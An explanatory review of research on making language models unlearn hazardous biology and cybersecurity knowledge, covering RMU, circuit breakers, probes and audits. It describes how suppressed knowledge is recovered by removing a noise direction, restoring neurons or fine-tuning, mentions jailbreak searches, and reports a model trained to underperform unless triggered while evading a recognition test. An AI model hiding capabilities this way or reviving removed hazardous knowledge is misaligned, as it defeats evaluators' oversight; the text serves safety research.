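Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$. For the chat model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. For the larger Yi-34B they used layer 15, with $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$. They changed only the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. MLPs are the parts of a layer that process each token separately, and they seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

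An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each computes an activation $a$ from the incoming hidden state and adds $a$ times its output vector $w$ to the residual stream. Take one neuron, and hidden states of only two numbers. On a hazardous token the rest of the model contributes (0, 2), the neuron has $a = 1$ and $w = (1, 0)$, and the hidden state is therefore (1, 2). Let the target $c\,u$ be (6, 8). One update then goes as follows:

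1. The forget loss is $(1-6)^2 + (2-8)^2 = 61$.
2. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $2a(h' - c\,u) = (-10, -12)$.
3. With a step size of 0.05, $w$ moves to (1.5, 0.6). The hidden state moves to (1.5, 2.6) and the loss falls to 49.4.

Suppose the same neuron has an activation of 0.1 on a harmless token. The update has shifted that token's hidden state by (0.05, 0.06), which gives a retain loss of only 0.0061, but $\alpha$ multiplies this loss by 1200. In the next update, the retain loss contributes a gradient of (12, 14.4) and the forget loss contributes (−9, −10.8), so $w$ moves part of the way back. If these were the only two tokens, the hazardous token's hidden state would settle about a thirteenth of the way to the target. A neuron that is inactive on harmless text adds no retain loss, so it can move the hidden state all the way. RMU therefore works largely through neurons that respond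 to hazardous text and little else. Like refusal, it depends on the model distinguishing hazardous text from harmless text.

The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered general biology papers for it, but RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. When the two were closely related, the model tended to learn what it was supposed to lose.

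### The scores in 2024

The table gives the original results in per cent, before and after RMU. Chance is 25% throughout. Mixtral-8x7B was the third model.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
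| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

These results were much better than those of older methods. The strongest of the three alternatives that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score by seven points. The chemistry scores are a useful control because Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the forget set, doubting that unlearning it justified the loss of general ability. The models' knowledge of chemistry hardly changed.

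The virology row shows that RMU can make a model less useful to a medical student. MMLU's virology questions come from an ordinary exam, and two of the three models fell to about chance on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removed too much virology knowledge. They suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as virologists and security professionals.

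They also offered evidence that RMU had removed the knowledge. Linear probes on the hidden states did little better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak strings broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. That experiment used one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. But further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the WMDP score, and Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers.

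### Why a corrupted hidden state ruins the answer

In 2025, Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what RMU should do to a model's output. They assume that training succeeds, so that every token of a hazardous prompt ends up with the hidden state $c\,u + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers and $W$ for the matrix that converts the last hidden state into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. Then, approximately,

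$$\text{logits} \approx W g(c\,u) + W J \varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the derivative of $g$ at $c\,u$. The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt, and only the second can vary with the question. The model therefore picks its next token with little regard to what the user asked. In a test on 3,260 WMDP questions, the highest logit at each step was generally lower in the RMU model than in the original, as one would expect of a model that is less confident in every word.

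The equation also explains why the jailbreak search failed. The search estimates how each change to the prompt would affect the output. If the hidden state at the layer RMU targets is nearly the same whatever the prompt, those estimates are close to zero and can't guide the search. This would happen even if the later layers still held all their original knowledge, so the failed search is weak evidence that RMU removed the knowledge.

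RMU is also sensitive to the choice of layer. Hidden states tend to grow longer in later layers, and when they are already longer than $c$, the forget loss fails to converge. Later layers also need a larger disturbance because they are less sensitive to noise in their input. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU scales $c$ to the length of the hidden states on the forget text, which makes the method work at most layers.

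### Clearing the noise

The assumption that $\varepsilon$ is small and random can be tested by removing the noise from the hidden state. This should leave nothing useful if the assumption holds, but should restore the knowledge if the model has only added noise to the hidden state it would have computed anyway.

Arditi and Chughtai ran this test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project from a course run by the AI safety organisation BlueDot Impact, later repeated it on another model. Arditi and Chughtai first compared the two versions of Zephyr on hazardous prompts. The hidden states were alike in the early layers and then diverged abruptly at the layer that RMU targets, where those of the RMU model became much longer. The average difference between the two sets of hidden states gave them an estimate $\hat n$ of the noise direction,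 one for biology and one for cybersecurity. They then subtracted whatever part of each hidden state lay along it:

$$h'' = h' - (\hat n \cdot h')\,\hat n$$

With this one change, the model again wrote coherent English on hazardous subjects, and its hidden states looked much more like the original model's. It regained about 71% of the score it had lost on WMDP biology and about 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. Applying those fractions to the scores Li and colleagues published would give roughly 54% in biology (63.7% before unlearning) and 35% in cybersecurity (44% before).

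So most of the effect on biology was suppression. The forget loss would be at its minimum if every hazardous token had exactly the same hidden state, and the later layers would then receive no information about the question. RMU training evidently stops far short of this, adding a lot of noise to the residual stream but leaving much of the original signal in place.

The best evidence that RMU does more than suppress knowledge is that some of it did not come back when the noise was cleared. One of Arditi and Chughtai's prompts asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to the drug oseltamivir. The original Zephyr named one, while the RMU model wrote "The" followed by blank lines. With the noise cleared, the RMU model replied fluently that no such mutation was known, much like the model that says Montenegro writes romance. At least for this prompt, clearing the noise restored the model's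 fluency but not the fact.

Arditi and Chughtai's explanation is that RMU reuses neurons. In the worked example, the neuron that once wrote (1, 0) into the residual stream on hazardous text now writes something close to the noise vector. If its old output helped the model recall a fact about influenza, that contribution is no longer in the weights, and subtracting the noise cannot recreate it. Arditi and Chughtai's attempts to check this explanation directly were inconclusive.

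The subtraction itself may do some damage, because it also deletes any genuine information along $\hat n$. This probably explains little of the unrecovered knowledge, since the subtraction affects one direction out of thousands, and MMLU scores stayed flat after the same operation in the BlueDot project. A more serious limit is that other methods might recover knowledge that this one doesn't. The restored share is therefore a minimum for what the model kept, and the remaining 29% in biology and 55% in cybersecurity are the most that RMU can have removed. Later retraining experiments lower those figures.

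*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* used an RMU version of Llama-3-8B. Clearing the noise raised its WMDP biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, which is 57% of the way back to the original model's 73.2%. Random directions produced no significant recovery. The project also examined what the model wrote when its answer had changed. Only 40% of these responses gave reasoning that supported the correct option. In 23% the text did not support the letter the model had chosen, and in 37% it was contradictory or incoherent. Some of this is lasting damage from RMU, since 37% of responses were also contradictory on questions the model had answered correctly all along, compared with about 7% for the original Llama. The samples were small, but they suggest that a recovered multiple-choice score overstates how much usable knowledge has returned.

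The same project tested whether RMU hides knowledge behind refusal. In a model trained with a variant of RMU, removing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but did not raise the WMDP score. Refusal and RMU's suppression seem to be separate, at least in that model, so an attacker who undoes one would still have to undo the other.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on RMU, adapted the idea behind it for a different purpose. They wanted a model that stops partway if it begins to write something harmful, whatever trick the attacker used. Refusal training often fails here because it mainly governs how a reply begins. If an attacker supplies the first few words of a compliant answer, the model may carry on.

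Their main method uses a rerouting loss on harmful text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the original hidden state $h$ and the new one $h'$. If the original is (3, 4), a new state of (4, 3) gives a loss of 0.96, and one of (4, −3), at a right angle, gives zero. Moving the state further, to (−3, −4), still gives zero because the loss cannot be negative. RMU sets a target direction and length for the hidden state, while circuit breaking only requires the new state to be at least 90 degrees from the original. Zou and colleagues also tried a random target and found that the cosine loss gave a better balance between robustness and general ability, without the tuning that RMU's constant $c$ needs.

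A second loss, the retain loss, keeps hidden states on ordinary text close to the originals, as in RMU. At step $t$ of $T$, the rerouting loss has a weight proportional to $1 - t/2T$ and the retain loss a weight proportional to $t/2T$, so training begins with the rerouting loss alone and ends with equal weights.

The training text matters as much as the loss. A model that already refuses well would rarely produce the harmful hidden states that the method needs to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues deleted the users' requests from the harmful examples and trained on the harmful replies alone. For ordinary text, they used everyday conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B, they added examples of correct refusals so that the model would keep refusing as before and the circuit breaker would act only when refusal failed.

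They tested the models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. Averaged over nine kinds of attack and a no-attack condition, Mistral-7B's compliance rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and Llama-3-8B's from 38.1% to 3.8%. When the attacker supplied the opening of the reply, Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked these models with a 100% success rate and argued that the original robustness claims may be overstated.

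Zou and colleagues say that their method removes a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. By ability they mean writing out a harmful reply, which is also what they measured. Their loss doesn't penalise a correct answer to an exam question on the same subject, nor does it require removing the facts from the weights. A circuit breaker can therefore succeed completely while the model retains all its knowledge of the subject, as long as the model never completes a harmful reply. This makes circuit breaking a deeper form of suppression rather than unlearning. Developers have also added it to models whose training data they had filtered.

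### Swapping the random vector for a concept

The first version of RMU pushed hidden states towards a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues simplified the method to use a random vector after finding that the extra length caused the effect and that a random direction lowered WMDP scores just as well. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reopened the question of whether the direction matters by examining what else changed in the model.

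They trained probes to distinguish, for example, true statements from false ones, and used each probe's weights as a concept vector $v$. On the forget text, their main method moves the hidden state towards

$$h + c\,v$$

where $h$ is the original hidden state. The retain loss is the same as RMU's. With a concept vector, WMDP scores fell about as far as with a random one, and the model also acquired a behaviour related to the concept. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

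| Concept vector | Model | Behaviour measured | Original model | Random vector | Concept vector | WMDP, original → concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Zephyr-7B | Correct answers on a test of common misconceptions | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 → 28.2 |
| Naming capitals | Zephyr-7B | Capital given for a country, with no instruction to do so | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 54.4 → 27.4 |
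| Positive sentiment | Zephyr-7B | Negative passages classified as negative | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 | 54.4 → 26.5 |
| Refusal | Llama-3-8B | Harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 58.7 → 31.8 |

None of these test prompts concerns pathogens or hacking, so the retain loss did not confine the change to hazardous text as intended. One likely reason is that the retain set again consisted of Wikipedia articles, which look nothing like a chat request or a bare country name. A random vector may also leak into ordinary prompts, but the leak is harder to notice because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, the vector is nearly at right angles to any given concept.

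Adding the same concept vectors to the hidden states of an unmodified model changed its behaviour but did not make it forget selectively. WMDP and MMLU scores either held steady or fell together, so the selectivity has to come from training. The random vector also has to stay fixed. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every step, the updates cancelled out and Zephyr's WMDP score fell only to 53.1%.

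A developer could use this to make an unlearned model decline politely instead of producing gibberish as an ordinary RMU model would, though the Llama-3-8B result shows how easily that overshoots. A related method, which removes the concept from hidden states on the forget text, shows the risk: it cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9% while lowering its WMDP score to 38.4%. Someone who checked only WMDP and MMLU might think the model had become safer. Dang and colleagues accept that their methods may amount to "superficial masking", with the knowledge still in the weights.

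### Newer models and other targets

RMU remains a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, from November 2026, reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores on two small models. But RMU doesn't transfer easily to every model. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) applied it to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and combined forgetting and retained general ability into a single score from 0 to 1. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but it didn't change the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and it moved Olmo3-7B's by only 0.01. Dang and colleagues also had limited success with Qwen2.5-7B, whose WMDP score fell only from 64.4% to 58.8% with a random vector.

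Tuning is part of the difficulty, since the best value of $\alpha$ varies widely between models. Atil and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ automatically during training and replaced both of RMU's squared distances with cosine losses, which depend only on the direction of a hidden state. This method beat RMU on three of the four models but scored zero on Llama-3.1-8B.

They also tried the same objective on toxic language, but it reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%. Models seem to represent hazardous facts and abusive tone differently. Earlier studies that Atil and colleagues review trace factual recall to particular tokens and layers, and find that later training leaves those locations mostly unchanged. Toxicity is more spread out. When Atil and colleagues trained a separate probe for toxicity at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of probes from different layers had a cosine similarity below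 0.5, so a direction that captures toxicity at one layer misses much of it at another.

Their second objective therefore works at nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. With $p_i$ for the toxicity direction at layer $i$ and $h'_i$ for the hidden state there at the last token of a toxic passage, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{toxic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \left(h'_i \cdot p_i\right)^2\right]$$

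The loss is zero when every hidden state is at a right angle to its layer's toxicity direction. Training with this loss reduced toxicity by a modest 6 to 24%, depending on the model. The reduction comes from pushing hidden states away from directions that a linear probe can find, so the model may still represent toxicity in some other way.

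## Reading the hidden states of unlearned models

Atil and colleagues pushed hidden states away from the directions a linear probe uses to detect toxicity. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly when a linear probe can extract no information about a concept from a hidden state, and which edit achieves this while changing the hidden state least.

### What linear erasure guarantees

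Let $X$ be a hidden state and $Z$ a label for the concept, such as whether a prompt is about a historical novelist or a romance novelist. An edit $r$ erases $Z$ linearly if no linear probe on $r(X)$ predicts $Z$ better than a constant guess, which gives every prompt the same probabilities. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same average hidden state after the edit:

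$$\mathbb{E}[r(X)\mid Z=z] = \mathbb{E}[r(X)] \quad \text{for every } z$$

Projecting out the difference between two averages, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, already makes those averages equal. But the numbers in a hidden state are correlated with each other, so a plain projection disturbs more than it has to. LEACE is the edit that moves the hidden states least, in average squared distance, among all those that combine a linear map with a constant shift:

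$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state. The matrix $W$ rescales hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions in which the class averages still differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +2 or −2 with equal chance for historical novelists, and always 0 for romance novelists. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, but a probe that squares the number gets the genre right every time. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, and they may recompute the label from earlier tokens. Belrose and colleagues tried applying the edit at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. The edit doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out.

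LEACE also requires a label. A genre is easy to label, but WMDP covers thousands of separate facts that no single variable describes. Testing whether such knowledge is still in the hidden states requires a more flexible probe.

### A secret that the output layer ignores

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, start from the observation that any test that looks only at outputs can miss information in the final hidden state. The output matrix converts this state into logits, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the hidden state in some direction shifts all the logits equally, information along that direction can't be detected from the output.

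Suppose a model's final hidden state has only two numbers. The first is always 1. The second is 3 when the prompt is about a historical novelist and −3 when it is about a romance novelist. The model has three possible answers, each with a pair of output weights.

| Answer | Weights before unlearning | Weights after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| "unsure" | (2, 0) | (2, 0.5) |
| "historical" | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
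| "romance" | (0, −1) | (0, 0.5) |

Before unlearning, the historical novelist's hidden state (1, 3) gives logits of 2 for "unsure", 3 for "historical" and −3 for "romance", so the model answers "historical" with a probability of 73%. It answers "romance" with the same probability for the romance novelist. After unlearning, the logits, in the same order, are 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5 for the historical novelist and 0.5, −1.5 and −1.5 for the romance novelist. In both cases "unsure" leads by 2, so its probability is 79% and each genre's is about 11%. No one could tell the two novelists apart from these probabilities. But the hidden states have not changed, and a probe that reads the sign of the second number is always right.

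Reisizadeh and colleagues generalise this with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Let $S$ be the secret, $R$ the final hidden state, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the next token. Suppose that moving along a direction $v$ shifts all logits equally, to within $\varepsilon$. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for a given secret, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the noise around it. Then

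$$I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12 \log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

where $N$ is the entropy power, a measure of how widely $\mu_S$ is spread. The limit on what leaks out depends on the output matrix, through $\varepsilon$. The floor on what remains inside depends only on the layers before it. Training can therefore bring the leak to zero without touching the floor.

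The bounds are idealised because they assume noise that is independent of the prompt, whereas in a real model the prompt fixes the hidden state. The floor is also zero for a secret with only a few possible values, such as a genre, even though the example shows that the information can be fully present. The theorem is best taken as a proof that output tests can miss everything, but it does not show that unlearning produces this gap in practice.

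### Probes that write out the answer

To look for the gap in real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues gave each layer of an unlearned model its own copy of the model's output matrix. They trained each copy on 80% of the forget questions to produce the answers from that layer's hidden states, keeping the rest of the model frozen, and tested it on the other 20%. They call this a generative probe because it writes text, whereas an ordinary probe picks from a list.

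One question came from MUSE's collection of BBC news articles: according to Elton John, in which year did Paul O'Grady host John and David Furnish's stag party? The correct answer is 2005, but a Llama-2-7B model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, and two other models, unlearned with variants of NPO, answered 2001 and 2000. For all three models, the probe decoded 2005 from layer 28, three layers before the last.

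The pattern was broadly the same on all three benchmarks. On TOFU, almost every method left more information in the hidden states than the output revealed. On MUSE, several unlearned models had almost stopped reciting the articles, but probes in many layers could still reproduce substantial parts of them. For short factual answers, the gap between hidden states and outputs was smaller because the outputs still leaked information. On a measure of how many of the right keywords the answers contain, the original model scored 63.7 and the unlearned models scored between 39 and 53.

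Reisizadeh and colleagues rewrote the WMDP biology questions as open questions and had a language model grade the answers. On the usual four-choice test, RMU looks better than NPO because it scores lower, at 31.2% against 42.5%. But the generative probe recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the NPO model. The linear probes that had failed on Li and colleagues' RMU models only chose among four options. Scrambling the order of the four candidates at one position is enough to defeat such a probe, but it can leave plenty of information in the hidden states for a probe that writes a whole answer.

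A generative probe's power helps it read hidden states but also makes its results harder to interpret. For Llama-2-7B, the probe has about 131 million adjustable weights and trains on long passages or on hundreds of answers like those it must give. Some of its success may come from learning what a typical answer looks like. That can hardly explain a date like 2005 in all three models, but it could raise an average score. Training the same probe on a model that had never seen the articles would show by how much.

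### Training a model against the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues then built the probe into the training. Their method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}}\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

where $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the best set of probes for the current weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}}$ is their average loss on the forget text. The forget loss is NPO's. A small probe loss means that the probes can predict the forget text well, so the minus sign rewards the model for making even the best probes fail. As the model changes, the probes have to train again, so the two sides keep adapting to each other.

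Relearning is a fairer test of PARS than another probe, because PARS did not train against it. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned MUSE model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. In the table, SAM is a version of NPO designed to find weights that can change slightly without bringing the knowledge back. Higher scores mean more leakage.

| Model | Verbatim copying, before → after relearning | Factual answers, before → after relearning |
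|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

After relearning, PARS copied 35% less than SAM and scored 10% lower on factual answers. (Reisizadeh and colleagues give 61% and 19% in their text, which do not match their table.) The improvement came with almost no loss of the model's other knowledge, and it suggests that clearing information from hidden states makes relearning harder. But 75 relearning steps were enough to bring back nearly half of the original copying.

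The gain was smaller on TOFU. PARS had the lowest leakage before relearning, 13.0 compared with 18.6 for NPO and 26.7 for the original model, but after relearning PARS and NPO tied at 20.4. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, the PARS model's leakage score was 73.7, compared with 84.3 for a model that had unlearned nothing. PARS also scored −104.6 on a membership inference test, while the original model and the other methods scored between −1.8 and −6.3. Lower is supposed to be better, but a score this extreme may be the kind of overshoot that MUSE's leakage score penalises.

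### The audit of 23 unlearned models

A probe is an addition to the model, so a sceptic can suspect that its results come from the probe itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) worked with the model's own neurons instead. As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, they studied public models that other groups had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The detailed figures here come from a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

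Shone and Dunlap began the audit by removing the answer letters that WMDP normally scores and comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the full text of each answer. Some of the models were close to chance when scored by letter, but 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer's text first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The low WMDP scores of those 14 models mostly reflected difficulty choosing the correct answer's letter. The text test can overstate a model's knowledge, because the right answer to an exam question is sometimes also the most natural-sounding one, and a model could rank it first without knowing the subject. The other nine models did worse on the text test, but this does not show that they lost the knowledge, since a method that disrupts all processing of cybersecurity text would also disrupt this test.

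凤凰网 describes two ways the methods lowered scores. One resembles a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. When the model reads such text, some of its neurons add a disturbance to the residual stream that disrupts later computation. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary letter test seem to work this way, and RMU's training objective encourages this kind of solution.

For two methods of this kind, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers found the direction in which unlearning had shifted the hidden states on cybersecurity questions and removed only that direction. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Arditi and Chughtai had done nearly the same to an RMU model and got a similar result, so this weakness is not limited to one method or subject.

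Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and TAR (which trains a model to resist later fine-tuning) work differently. In these models, the answer seems to form around the middle layers and then be suppressed shortly before the output. Training had amplified a group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically to between 3 and 50 times their former strength, and in TAR to several hundred times. This is close to the case the separation theorem allows, where the earlier layers keep the information and the last ones stop it from affecting the answer. It also fits the stag party example, where the probe read the correct year three layers before the end.

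Each model has about 460,000 neurons. In several of them, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

### How many neurons a fact involves

Restoring those few dozen neurons probably lifted a block on the facts. If the neurons had stored the facts themselves, the result would prove little, because restoring them would have put the facts back. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to find out which ones a model uses to recall a fact. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got one fact wrong. According to 凤凰网, 15 of the 18 facts they tested needed changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. If one fact involves that many, a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain the answers to a whole range of cybersecurity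 questions.

Each neuron in the later processing of a fact tends to contribute something related to that fact. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with a tool that shows which words they make more likely. When they disabled the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model replaced Gabriel García Márquez with Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author who fits the remaining clues. One would expect this kind of answer if a single fact had really been removed, and judged by output alone, it looks just like the answer from the model that says Montenegro writes romance.

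The findings are less encouraging for deleting a whole subject this way. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" when the question is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove hacking knowledge would also damage a piece of religious knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But a neuron can still contribute the same word to unrelated facts, as this one does, so a list of "hazardous neurons" would not separate the hazardous facts from the harmless ones.

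### A recognition test

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) provides evidence on the other side by adapting the concealed information test, which police use in some countries. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime, such as the murder weapon, among several plausible alternatives, and watches for a stronger bodily response to the true one. The paper examines a model's hidden states instead of bodily responses.

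The method takes multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. It records the hidden state $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$ of question $q$. Then it averages the difference between the correct option $c$ and the $k-1$ wrong ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\left(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne c} x_{q,j}\right)$$

where $K$ is the set of known questions. For a new question, the option whose hidden state lies furthest along $w$ counts as the one the model recognises. The result is a recognition score, the share of questions on which that option is the correct one. Guessing gives 0.25, and questions that the model never knew give between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the model.

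Dingeto first told eight models to give wrong answers on purpose. Recognition of the correct answer stayed between 0.70 and 0.87. The direction also seems to have some effect on how the model answers. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, against 0.5% for random directions. Dingeto then tested models that others had altered, including a password-locked model, which shows its ability only if the prompt contains a password.

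| Model | What had been done to it | Recognition before | Recognition after | Level for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Password lock | – | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Circuit breakers | – | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | – |
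| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | – |

The circuit-breaker row shows the clearest result in the table. The model still identified nine in ten correct answers, which confirms that circuit breaking suppresses restricted concepts rather than removing them.

With RMU, by contrast, recognition fell to about the level of questions the model had never known. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, recognition in that subject dropped to 0.34, below the 0.42 for unknown questions. Recognition also fell in biology, from 0.91 to 0.68, and in chemistry, from 0.76 to 0.51, though neither was unlearned. Dingeto interprets the results as separating concealment, which leaves recognition intact, from erasure, which lowers it.

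### Whether the results conflict

Dingeto calls knowledge erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it out while the weights stay the same. The definition deliberately leaves out relearning, and Dingeto does not dispute that light fine-tuning can restore some of what RMU and NPO took away. It also leaves out edits to hidden states. Subtracting the noise from the hidden states of an RMU version of Zephyr brought back most of the lost biology score without changing the weights or using a special prompt. Knowledge in an RMU model can therefore count as erased under Dingeto's definition even when the model is far from equivalent to one that never learned the material.

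The measurements for RMU are compatible. The recognition test measures one particular contrast, at one token per option, and RMU's disturbance affects the same hidden states and evidently ruins that contrast. Clearing the disturbance, or training a probe with millions of weights to work around it, can still recover information that a single direction misses. Dingeto shows that the answer is not available to the RMU model in the usual form. That benefits a user who can only send prompts, and it may not much hinder someone who has downloaded the weights.

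The NPO results are harder to reconcile. If an NPO model computes the answer in its middle layers and suppresses it only near the output, as the audit found for cybersecurity, a test that reads the middle layers should detect it. Recognition of 0.51 in Zephyr partly fits that account, but recognition fell to 0.38 in Qwen, which does not. The subjects differed, and Dingeto says that the publicly available models had lost more knowledge than they should have, so the NPO run on Qwen may have been less precise. Finding out would require running both tests on the same models.

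A model can also have a low recognition score while keeping the knowledge. Dingeto trained a model to answer badly unless it saw a trigger, and to keep its recognition score down. The score fell to the level for unknown questions, yet with the trigger the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly. Ordinary unlearning doesn't train against this test, so the result doesn't show that RMU or NPO models are doing anything similar. But it does mean that a low score shows only that this signal is missing, though a high score is still good evidence that a model has kept the knowledge.

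### Measuring depth by exchanging hidden states

A graded score of how fully a model has lost a fact would be more useful than a verdict of "hidden" or "gone". Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) propose such a score in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. It compares three models: a full model trained on everything, an untaught model that never saw the forget set, and the unlearned model. Activation patching means copying a hidden state from one run into another and observing what changes. Here the hidden states are copied into the full model because it is known to be able to use the fact if they contain it.

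1. Give the full model a question together with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of each token in the answer.
2. Give the untaught model the same text. Copy its hidden states at one layer, at the positions that predict the answer, into the full model. The average log-probability of the answer drops by some amount $\Delta^{\mathrm{untaught}}_\ell$.
3. Do the same with hidden states from the unlearned model, which gives $\Delta^{\mathrm{unlearned}}_\ell$.
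4. Repeat for every layer, and ignore the layers where $\Delta^{\mathrm{untaught}}_\ell$ is 0.05 or less, since they hold little of the fact.

The depth score for one question is then

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \min\!\left(\max(\Delta^{\mathrm{unlearned}}_\ell, 0),\ \Delta^{\mathrm{untaught}}_\ell\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\mathrm{untaught}}_\ell}$$

Suppose the untaught model's hidden states lower the log-probability by 0.02, 0.5 and 2.0 at three layers, and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.02, 0.1 and 1.5. The score excludes the first layer and equals (0.1 + 1.5) / (0.5 + 2.0) = 0.64. A score of 0 means the full model can recover the fact from the unlearned model's hidden states as easily as from its own. At a score of 1, those hidden states are no more useful for recovering the fact than the hidden states of the untaught model, which was never trained on it.

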